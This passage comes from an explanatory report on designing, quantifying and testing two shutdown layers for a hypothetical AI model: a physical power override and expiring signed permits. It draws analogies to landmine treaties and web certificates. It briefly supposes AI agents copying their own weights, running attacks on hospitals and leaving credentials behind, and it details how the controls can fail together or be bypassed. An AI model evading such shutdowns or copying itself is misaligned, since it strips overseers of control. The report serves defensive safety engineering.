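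Drift might be easier to catch early than the table suggests. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A monitor like that could suspend a single task long before anyone considered stopping the whole model. But nobody has shown that it would work as well on real customers' tasks in a service like the invented one.

In the portfolio, oven and desalination cases, harm can happen while both layers are working as designed, so the protection has to be where the harm occurs. A broker can delay unusually large sales, and an oven can have a switch that a child can reach. A country that depends on desalination needs stored water whether or not it uses AI. According to Perez, a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

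## Arranging the redundancy and calculating what it adds

When two protective devices guard the same system, the designer has to decide how to combine them. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either device can stop the system alone. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, the system stops only if both devices signal a stop.

### Either layer, or both together

Suppose the override fails to stop the invented model in 5% of dangerous events, and the end date fails to take effect 2% of the time. Suppose also that in each 180-day term, the override has a 4% chance of causing a false stop and the permits have a 1% chance. The table uses these assumed rates and treats the failures as independent.

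| Arrangement | Dangerous events it never stops | Chance of a false stop per term |
|---|---|---|
| Override alone | 5% | 4% |
| End date alone | 2% | 1% |
| Either layer can stop the model | 0.1% | About 5% |
| Both layers must agree | About 7% | 0.04% at most |

Requiring the end date and the red button to agree is much worse than the ordinary trade between missed stops and false stops shown in the table. The button would no longer stop the model quickly, because the end date can't signal a stop before day 180. Pressing the button on day 20 would do nothing for 160 days. The end date would also no longer work on its own, since the model would keep running past day 180 unless somebody had pressed the button.

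False stops still disrupt service. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes how to calculate lost production as well as lost safety. In the invented case, a 5% chance per term means about one false stop every ten years, during which customers would use the fallback. That disruption is small enough to justify the arrangement in which either layer can stop the model.

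Voting makes more sense inside a layer. The three signing devices already vote, because a permit needs two signatures. If each device had a 1% chance of wrongly signing, independently of the others, the chance of at least two doing so would be about 0.03%. The same calculation applies to wrongly refusing, so two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error. Voting works here because the three devices evaluate the same question at the same time, whereas the end date and the override respond to different things.

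### Rules for connecting the layers

If either layer can stop the model, the model can run only when both allow it. Three design rules follow from this logic, though no AI standard requires them.

Neither layer should be able to disable the other. If a fault in the override also disabled the permit controllers in a fifth of the cases where the override failed, both layers would fail in at least 1% of dangerous events, ten times the figure in the table. Messages between the layers should therefore only be able to add a stop. The hold that a tripped override places on the signing devices is acceptable because it can only block permits, but the signing devices should not be able to close the breakers, since that could restore power.

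Renewal must not clear a tripped override. The signing devices approve new permits automatically every day, so if a new permit could restore the power, an emergency stop would last a day at most. Extending the end date must not clear the override either.

A restart requires both a reset override and an end date that is still in the future. Suppose the people responsible for each condition would approve 10% of dangerous restarts. If the two decisions are independent, requiring both approvals lets through 1% of dangerous restarts, while accepting either one lets through 19%.

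The end-date approval can be outdated, though. If staff trip the override on day 100, the end date of day 180 still stands, but the developer set it before anyone knew about the problem. The restart would then depend entirely on the head of security and the outside assessor. After any stop that wasn't an obvious accident, one of the reviewers should also confirm or shorten the end date, which either can already do alone.

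### When failure probabilities don't multiply

The figure of 0.1% for both layers failing came from multiplying 5% by 2%. The general rule is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{override fails}) \times P(\text{date fails, given that the override has failed}).$$

The end date's ordinary 2% failure rate is the correct last term only if the end date is equally likely to fail whether or not the override does. If a shared password or a falsified log, for instance, makes the end date more likely to fail when the override fails, the correct number is higher. At 50%, both layers would fail in 2.5% of dangerous events, 25 times as often as at 2%.

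The layers can be dependent even if they share no equipment. Suppose that in well-staffed months the override fails 1% of the time and the date 0.4%, and that in short-staffed months the figures are 9% and 3.6%. If the two kinds of month are equally common, the averages are still 5% and 2%. Within each kind of month the layers fail independently. But the chance that both fail is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 \times 0.004) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.09 \times 0.036) \approx 0.16\%,$$

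because the bad months are bad for both. A developer that multiplied the averages would get 0.1% and underestimate the risk by about two fifths.

### The beta-factor model

The usual correction for shared, or common-cause, failures comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard describes a redundant system as having several channels, each able to do the same job. IEC (2000) includes an annex on estimating the effect of common-cause failures.

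The model assumes that a fraction of each channel's failures, called beta ($\beta$), has causes that strike every channel at once. The rest are independent. If two identical channels each fail with probability $q$, then approximately

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2.$$

The standard works with failure rates over time, but the same idea applies to failures per emergency. If two identical emergency buttons each fail in 5% of emergencies and $\beta$ is zero, both fail in 0.25% of emergencies. With $\beta$ at 10%, shared failures alone account for 0.5%, and the total is about 0.7%. A third identical button would reduce this only to about 0.5%, since the shared failures would disable it too.

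Engineers often estimate $\beta$ with a scored checklist. *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* includes questions about whether the signal cables are separate at every point and whether the channels use different technologies, such as one electronic and one mechanical. It also covers whether separate people developed the channels from separate requirements without communicating. The invented developer could ask these questions about its two layers, and the answers would be useful even without a score.

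The formula fits the two layers badly because it needs a single failure probability, and the override fails in 5% of dangerous events while the end date fails in 2%. If $\beta$ were 50% and the developer applied it to the override, shared failures would happen in 2.5% of dangerous events, which is impossible because the end date fails in only 2% for any reason. Nero (2025), an independent researcher, criticizes a related method in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* for assuming that all channels are equally likely to fail. He gives each channel its own beta, which lowered the combined beta by 4% to 28% in his case studies. Those cases are industrial safety systems, so they are weak evidence for the size of the correction in AI systems.

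Timing is another problem. Two identical pressure sensors have to respond to the same surge at once, but the developer may need the override on day 20 and the end date on day 180. A brief power failure on day 20 could defeat the override without affecting the end date, while a corrupt administrator could defeat both, months apart. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote the standard's definition of a common-cause failure, which requires the channels to fail concurrently, and one from a NASA guide, which counts failures from a shared cause at any time during a mission. The NASA definition fits this design better because it includes failures that happen months apart.

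It is therefore better to estimate directly how often the end date would fail when the override has already failed. Nobody has the data to do this for AI. Process engineers can calculate a device's average probability of failure on demand from records of its faults and tests, as the workshop *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) does for a typical example. The developer has one new design and no such records, so it makes sense to try a range of values and see how much the answer changes.

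### Calculating the remaining exposure

Suppose again that a danger is equally likely to begin at any time in the 180 days, which leaves 90 days on average. In 95% of cases the override stops the model, and for now the calculation treats this as immediate. In the other 5%, the model runs until the end date. If the date always holds, the expected remaining exposure for each dangerous event is

$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 90 = 4.5 \text{ days}.$$

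Now let the end date fail in a fraction $c$ of the cases where the override has failed. Suppose the model then runs for 730 days from the start of the danger, until someone outside the company notices it. The expected exposure becomes

$$0.05 \times \big[(1-c) \times 90 + c \times 730\big].$$

If $c$ is 2%, the part in brackets is 88.2 plus 14.6, or 102.8 days, and the result is about 5.1 days. If $c$ is 50%, the part in brackets is 410 days and the result is 20.5 days.

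| What protects the system | Expected exposure per dangerous event |
|---|---|
| End date alone, always holds | 90 days |
| Override alone, with no end date | 36.5 days |
| Both, but the date fails in half of the override's failures | 20.5 days |
| Both, and the date fails in 2% of them | 5.1 days |
| Both, and the date always holds | 4.5 days |
| Override, with a seven-day permit reliably withheld if it fails | 0.18 days |

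The second row assumes that the model also runs for 730 days whenever the override fails. Adding an end date that fails 2% of the time reduces the exposure from 36.5 days to 5.1, and making that date perfect reduces it by only another 0.6. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adding the second layer, even if it is imperfect. This assumes that the two layers don't tend to fail together, which would quadruple the exposure.

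The last row applies when staff discover that the button hasn't worked and stop the signing devices from issuing permits. If servers renew their seven-day permits only when the old ones run out, a permit has 3.5 days left on average, and $0.05 \times 3.5$ is about 0.18 days, or just over four hours. The invented controllers renew daily, so a permit has between six and seven days left. The average of 6.5 gives about 0.33 days, or eight hours. Daily renewal therefore adds about four hours, but it lets a site keep running for almost a week after its connection breaks.

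Both figures are too optimistic, because someone has to know that permits should stop. Suppose that in 4 of the 5 percentage points nobody notices the danger, and only in the remaining one does the button fail. Permits go on renewing in the unnoticed cases, so the exposure is

$$0.04 \times 90 + 0.01 \times 6.5 \approx 3.7 \text{ days}.$$

The permits then save less than a day compared with a fixed end date. They help a great deal when the button is broken but do almost nothing about a danger that nobody notices, which is probably the more common failure.

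These numbers also allow a rough check on whether the end date is worth its false stops. If each term has a 1% chance of a dangerous event, adding the date to the override prevents about 0.3 days of dangerous running per term on average. A 1% chance of a false stop that puts customers on the fallback for a day means losing 0.01 days of normal service on average. The date looks well worth it on these assumptions, though they leave out the disruption of the planned retirement.

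### What the averages hide

The table treats the override as immediate, which leaves out the time people take to notice a problem. If they need three days, successful stops add about 2.8 days of exposure to every figure that includes the override. Cutting the time to notice to one day would save about 1.9 days of exposure, three times what would be saved by replacing an end date that fails 2% of the time with a perfect one. A developer who can fund only one improvement should probably choose faster detection.

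The average of 5.1 days also doesn't describe a typical event. In 95 of 100 events the model stops promptly, and in most of the others it runs for weeks or months. About one event in a thousand lasts two years. These two-year events contribute 14% of the average, or 89% when $c$ is 50%. People deciding whether a model is safe enough to release should look at the chance of a very long exposure as well as the average.

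More seriously, days of running are a poor measure of harm. Over a fast connection, a model's weights can be copied elsewhere in minutes, and stopping the model that afternoon doesn't bring them back. Suppose a danger causes \$1 million of damage in the first ten minutes and \$10,000 a day after that. With only an end date, the average exposure is 90 days and the average damage is \$1.9 million. Adding the override reduces the exposure to 4.5 days, or by 95%, but reduces the damage only to about \$1.05 million, or by 45%. Neither layer prevents the first \$1 million of damage unless someone presses the button within those ten minutes.

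Assuming that danger begins at a random time can make the estimate of expected exposure too high or too low. If danger always began in the last ten days, the average wait for the end date would be five days and the expected exposure only a quarter of a day. The AI model wouldn't be any safer, and it might be less safe if a known end date encouraged misconduct. If flaws in a new version tended to appear in the first 30 days, the average wait would be 165 days and the expected exposure about 8.3 days. Extending the run also raises the expected exposure, which is 6 days for a full 240-day run with a reliable end date if danger begins at a random time.

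### Landmines with a backup

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on landmines, sets a reliability target for two shutdown layers in anti-personnel mines that armies scatter by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable, so that with both mechanisms no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

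The treaty doesn't state how reliable the backup must be by itself, but the two limits imply it. Of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may fail to self-destruct. At most one may still work at day 120, so the backup has to disable 99 of those 100. In symbols, if $b$ is the backup's failure rate among mines that haven't destroyed themselves,

$$0.10 \times b \le 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad b \le 0.01.$$

A mine that self-destructs 95% of the time could have a backup that fails 2% of the time. This assumes that no mine self-destructs late, between day 30 and day 120. If some do, the backup can be slightly less reliable.

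The 99% applies to mines whose main mechanism has already failed, and these may not be typical. If hard landings broke both mechanisms in two out of every hundred of these mines, two in a thousand of all mines would stay active and the design would miss its target, even if the backup worked 99% of the time in mines that landed softly. The treaty avoids this mistake by setting its limit for both mechanisms "in combination". The invented developer can also set a combined limit. If it wants no more than one dangerous event in a thousand to escape both layers, and the override fails in 5% of them, the end date may fail in no more than 2% of the cases where the override fails.

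The treaty defines the backup as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine needs, such as a battery. If the same battery powers the self-destruct timer and the fuse, a flat battery prevents self-destruction but also makes the mine inoperable. Sharing the battery therefore makes the backup more likely to work when the main mechanism fails. Permits can have the same advantage. If a cut cable keeps the stop signal from reaching the second data centre and also blocks permit renewals there, the model at that site stops within a week.

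The protocol also forbids self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it, could still work after the mine deactivates. AI developers have a similar reason to ensure that an agent's credentials and scheduled tasks don't outlast the model that created them.

Countries could postpone the requirements for older mines for up to nine years, but during that time scattered mines still needed at least one of the two mechanisms. The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 106 parties and an entry-into-force date of 3 December 1998. The percentages are requirements for design and construction, so they don't show how mines have performed in the field. Both mechanisms also depend on time, so the treaty offers no guidance on a stop that people trigger.

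### Expiry and revocation on the web

Web certificates combine a time limit with a stop on demand. A certificate is a signed file that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers connecting to the site reject the certificate after its expiry date, and the organisation that issued it can revoke it earlier, such as when someone steals the key. Revocation is a message rather than a physical switch, but it has the same purpose as the emergency stop, and researchers have measured how often it works.

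Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, studied 675,000 certificates that stayed valid after the registration of the website's name had ended, so the former owner could still hold a working certificate for it. The median certificate remained valid for 75 days after the registration ended, and issuers revoked only 4.3% of the certificates before they expired. Like the escalator button at Davis station, revocation was rarely used but worked very well when it was, typically cutting the remaining period by 92%.

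A leaked key is a clearer emergency, but the results are similar. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, searched for website keys that people had accidentally published. In September 2025 they found 2,622 with unexpired certificates, and issuers had revoked only 80. The researchers emailed the owners more than 4,300 warnings, but few replied, so they asked the issuers to revoke the certificates. By January 2026, 58% of the certificates had expired, 18.5% were on the revoked list and 3% were still good. The list did not cover most of the rest. The count favours expiry because the software checks the date first, so a certificate that was revoked and later expired appears only as expired.

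A revoked certificate may still work. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) explains that if a browser can't reach the service that reports revocations, it usually connects anyway, so an attacker can defeat the stop by blocking the query. Browsers can store a list of revocations instead, but *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites earlier research in which Chrome's list covered only 0.35% of them. Firefox now uses a compact format that, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, holds every revocation in about 300 kilobytes of updates a day, while Chrome's list remains hand-picked. The new format solves the delivery problem, but someone still has to revoke the certificate first.

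Website certificates are therefore getting shorter lifetimes. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), issuers and browser makers voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Ferry and colleagues report interim limits of 200 days from March 2026 and 100 days from March 2027. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers that voted supported the ballot, while five issuers abstained and none opposed it. The ballot calls relying solely on revocation "untenable", partly because several parties must act before it takes effect, but describes validity periods as "incredibly reliable".

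Some certificates already have shorter lifetimes. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) reports that the issuer Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, close to the seven days of the invented permit. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, says its six-day certificates carry no addresses for checking revocation, so expiry has in effect replaced that layer. These certificates remain optional, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that there is no plan to make them the default.

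Shortening certificate lifetimes reduces exposure more reliably than it reduces the number of bad certificates. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, estimated that lowering the limit from 398 days to 90 would cut the time outsiders hold valid keys by 75%. But in slides for the CA/Browser Forum, also titled *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma (2024) estimated that the number of such certificates would fall by between 1% and 56%, depending on the cause. A shorter permit would probably have the same effect on the invented model, reducing the time a dangerous copy could run without making the danger less likely.

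The measurements also help test two assumptions in the exposure calculation. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues studied a system that links website names to cryptocurrency wallets, whose older type of link never expires. About 24% of those links had outlived the registration they were based on, compared with roughly 3% of the certificates. The outdated links had a median age of 1.9 years, and nobody had cleared any of them, so two years is a plausible length for an unnoticed failure. The comparison with certificates is less reliable, because the wallet links had built up over seven years and the certificates over six months.

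The assumption about random timing was less accurate. Most of the certificates lasted 90 days, so if registrations had ended at random times, about 45 days would have remained on average. The median remaining time was 75 days because nearly four in five of the domain names disappeared within 18 days of registration. The study covered only new websites, where early trouble is common, but the same may be true of newly released models.

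The developer should still keep the override rather than rely on short permits alone. The red button has to reach only two rooms, whereas revocation has to reach browsers all over the world. Leaving a stolen website key valid for six days is also less risky than letting an agent that is breaking into hospitals run for that long. The developer should copy how browsers enforce the expiry date with a check that website owners can't switch off.

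The design should also account for owners who get around expiry by renewing a certificate with the same leaked key. Ferry and colleagues found that one leaked key had been used in 4,614 certificates over three years, and that about a fifth of the leaked keys from GitHub that still had valid certificates had been public for two years or more. When issuers revoke a certificate because its key has leaked, they also ban the key from future certificates, so a renewal can't undo the revocation. The invented signing devices need an equivalent ban. If someone trips the override, the hold should apply to the model's weights. Otherwise, the developer could release the same model under a new name and get permits for another 180 days.

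## Testing both layers and judging the design

An emergency stop is idle nearly all the time, so it can break without anyone noticing. A jammed breaker, for example, carries current as well as a working one. According to notes on safety systems from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, faults in equipment like this may stay hidden until someone tests it or needs it, as happened at Salem.

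The permits have the same weakness, even though the invented controllers renew them every day. These renewals show that the signing devices can approve a request, but not that they would refuse one after the end date.

### How often to test

If a hidden fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, it lasts for half the interval on average. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore approximately

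$$\frac{\lambda \times T}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of hidden dangerous faults a year and $T$ is the number of years between tests. Suppose the override develops 0.1 such faults a year, or one every ten years. With yearly tests, the result is $0.1 \times 1 / 2$, or 5%. With quarterly tests it is $0.1 \times 0.25 / 2$, or 1.25%. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also interpret this figure as the share of the time that the stop is out of order. On average, that is about 18 days a year with yearly tests and less than five with quarterly ones.

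The exposure calculation assumed that the button itself fails in 1% of dangerous events. If the button develops 0.1 faults a year, the developer would have to test it about every 73 days to achieve that 1%. These tests would not help in the other 4% of events, in which nobody notices the danger.

*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, applies the formula only if real emergencies happen at most once a year and at most twice as often as tests, and if repairs are quick compared with the time between tests. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* adds that the tests and repairs must be perfect and the failure rate very small. If nobody tested the override for ten years, the formula would give 50%, but the true average would be about 37%, because a stop that has already broken can't break again.

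The formula suits the override better than the end date, which has to work about twice a year if each version lasts 180 days. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) explain that IEC 61511, a safety standard for the process industry, distinguishes between low-demand and high-demand functions. The end date also has to work on a known day, so its chance of failing depends on how long before that day it was last tested. At 0.1 faults a year, the chance of a hidden fault on day 180 is about 5% if the last test was at release and 0.3% if it was on day 170.

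### Why partial tests leave a gap

HSE's illustrative example is a valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. Its average probability of failure is 3.2%. Moving the valve partway every three months finds some of the faults and reduces the figure to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests couldn't reduce it below 1.4%, because the remaining faults would go unnoticed until the next full test. *Safety*, a trade article, calls the share of dangerous faults that a test finds its "proof test coverage" and warns that people often overlook it.

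A partial test of the override might check the button and its wiring without opening the breakers. Suppose this test can detect faults that arise at a rate of 0.06 a year, while faults that arise at a rate of 0.04 a year can be detected only by opening the breakers.

| Button and wiring | Breakers | Average probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | Once a year | 2.75% |
| Every week | Once a year | About 2.1% |
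| Every quarter | Twice a year | 1.75% |

Opening the breakers one more time each year helps more than 48 extra checks of the wiring. But opening them every day would be a mistake, because frequent use probably wore out the devices at Salem.

### Six tests in order

The test programme below is inferred from the invented design, not from a published standard. It begins with one test copy and ends with the whole service, so the early tests can find faults while they are still easy to fix.

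| Test | What counts as a pass | What a partial test misses | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Let a permit lapse on a test copy | The instance ends on time, the key and decrypted weights are gone from memory, and a restart fails | A server that has run for an hour may stop when one that has run for months doesn't | One more copy of the weights to guard |
| 2. Set a clock wrong | The server still stops by the permit's true expiry time, and the signing devices reject the false date | Changing only a server's clock leaves the signing devices' clocks untested | A permit that is valid past the end date |
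| 3. Trip one site under load, with backup power available | Meters show no current to the racks after 30 seconds, while the cooling and the fallback keep running | Bypassing the breakers can miss a stuck latch | Lost work, damaged logs or damaged hardware |
| 4. Test each layer with the other disabled | Each layer stops the model alone and on time | In a joint test, a working layer can hide a broken one | Someone forgets to reconnect a layer |
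| 5. Attempt a restart with only one approval | The racks stay off, the signing devices refuse a permit, and staff get an alert | Trying one person's key leaves the other person's untested | The model starts without proper approval |
| 6. Run the full retirement before the real date | Every server stops, requests get an error, and the fallback carries the full load | A rehearsal at one site can miss a forgotten instance or a shortage of chips at the other | An outage |

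The permit test needs two runs. In one, staff cut the server's connection. In the other, they leave it connected and have the signing devices refuse to renew the permit. Only this run tests the refusal. Afterwards, staff should delete the test copy and record the deletion.

Staff should test the clocks by setting them back, setting them forward and freezing them. The developer should use signing keys for this test that the ordinary controllers don't accept. Then, if a signing device approves a permit with a false date, nobody can use that permit to run the real service. A clock that runs ahead should at worst stop the model early.

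Any of the four red buttons normally stops both sites, so to test one site alone, staff at the other should disconnect the incoming signal from their switches. They should still record whether the signal arrives within five seconds. The joint stop needs its own test, which can follow the retirement rehearsal while customers are already on the fallback. The developer should include practice tasks in the load, such as moving appointments between two dummy calendars, to see whether agents end in a safe state. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs, so staff should compare them with a record kept elsewhere.

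Disabling one layer to test the other can produce a misleading pass. The signing devices renew permits only while they receive a signal that the override works. If testers disable the override, the permits will lapse because the signal is missing, whether or not the end date works, so testers have to simulate the signal, preferably on an isolated server. When they test the override, the permits should have several days left, so that an expired permit can't explain the stop. Both layers need a short retest once staff have reconnected them.

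During the restart test, the room should stay disconnected from the stored weights, so nothing loads if the locks fail. Testers should try each approver's key alone, then a new permit, an extended end date and the same weights under another name. None of these should start the model.

The retirement rehearsal could take place on about day 110, before the deadline for extension requests. The signing devices can issue permits that all expire at the same hour, then issue no new ones for four hours. Restarting the model afterwards takes the usual two approvals. Changing the end date for the rehearsal instead would be unwise, because moving it back would amount to an extension. A shorter permit test on about day 170 would catch faults that began after the rehearsal and still leave time for repairs.

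If the override fails any of these tests, customers should stay on the fallback until it passes a retest.

### What developers report about drills

The public evidence is thin and comes mostly from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and asked which emergency measures they had in place. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, selected the option for a full live drill or simulation in the past 12 months. It also reported testing a worldwide return to an earlier model version within 12 hours. OpenAI described a real response rather than a drill, its withdrawal of the overly agreeable GPT-4o update. Anthropic referred to its policy documents, and the published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

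In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and xAI reported that they had successfully tested returning to an earlier version. Neither they nor OpenAI selected the live drill. The answers don't describe what happened in any drill, and a ticked box is weak evidence of a developer's overall safety. The 2026 index gave Z.ai a D− overall, although it credited the company with some meaningful preparation for incidents.

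Neither survey included a question about cutting power, so the answers provide no evidence that any developer has tested a physical override. Being able to return to an earlier version within 12 hours is useful, but that is far too slow to stop an agent that is copying its weights.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down when it was withdrawn in June 2026, according to a news report cited by Perez. The withdrawal is better evidence than a written plan, but it is evidence about stopping customers' access, not about cutting power to the racks. Perez also finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't provide for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft comes closer by asking developers, in its standard, to describe how they would undo a release and how long the rollback would take to reach every user.

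RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers set rules for escalating an emergency and hold regular training exercises. Exercises might also reduce the more common kind of override failure, in which the equipment works but nobody uses it.

### Should everyone stop twice a year?

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for compulsory drills. It suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and punishing companies that don't comply. It compares the drills to the hourly messages that operators send to test the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

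With a common drill, no company would lose customers to a rival that stayed open, and users would discover which of their systems couldn't work without AI. The planned interruption would be only ten minutes a year. At the assumed fault rate, a full test every six months would also keep the override's average probability of failure at 2.5%.

But stopping every service at once could remove the fallbacks, so a bank that normally switched to another company's model would have nothing to switch to. Five minutes is long enough to cut the power in the invented case and check the meters, but not to restart. A drill that only blocked answers would fit into five minutes but wouldn't test the breakers. If every company cut power at the same time, the sudden drop in demand could strain the grid.

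The hotline comparison supports a different schedule, because a test message doesn't interrupt anything. Developers could check alarms and signals every day and stop their services less often, on different dates. ControlAI's six-month interval is reasonable for the full stops. Penalties should apply to companies that skip a drill or falsify the results, but not to those that honestly report a failure. Penalizing honest reports would lead developers to choose tests they know they can pass.

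### Why outsiders should run some tests

People who build a safeguard tend to test it against the failures they anticipated. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the report. The test covered monitoring rather than shutdown, but it supports giving outsiders enough time and access to attack the override and permits too.

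Outsiders also have less reason to declare a pass when a failure would delay a release. That advantage shrinks if the developer chooses the testers, pays them and can keep their findings private. A tester who learns how to defeat the override could also use or leak that knowledge. The invented developer should let the testers choose the date and the servers, but accompany them in the switch rooms and not let them keep any keys. The testers' full results should go directly to the two reviewers who decide on extensions.

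The testers should also agree on the pass marks beforehand. Otherwise, they could decide that a stop that took 50 seconds instead of 30 was acceptable once they had seen the result. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar sequence for assessing AI applications, setting objectives and criteria before turning to measures and an overall judgement.

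An outside auditor might not test a stop. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 recommends an independent auditor or evaluator, but Perez notes that it doesn't cover halting a system.

### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer should ask for records that could have shown a failure, and should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a short run of successes. An override that fails 20% of the time would still pass four tests in a row about 41% of the time. A year of successful quarterly tests therefore can't establish that the failure rate is as low as 1.25%, so the developer also needs reliability data for the individual parts.

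| Claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The model stops on its end date | Permit expiry and stop times for every server in the last rehearsal, and a refused request for a later permit |
| The override works with backup power on | Separate meter readings from the last trip under load |
| Each layer works alone | Separate test records, and retests after staff reconnected both layers |
| The override rarely fails | Fault records for its parts, the dates of full tests, and the faults that partial tests can't find |
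| One weakness can't easily defeat both layers | The accounts, clocks, suppliers and staff that each layer depends on |
| Nobody can restart the model alone | Records of failed attempts with each approver's key |
| The fallback is ready | Results at full load, and its own end date |
| The developer fixes what tests find | Every failed test, with the repair and the retest |
| The developer knows what it can't stop | A dated list of known copies that neither layer reaches, with who holds each one and how the developer searched |

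The list of copies should include licensed versions, research copies, old checkpoints and any copies known to be stolen. If the list is empty, the reviewer should ask to see the search records.
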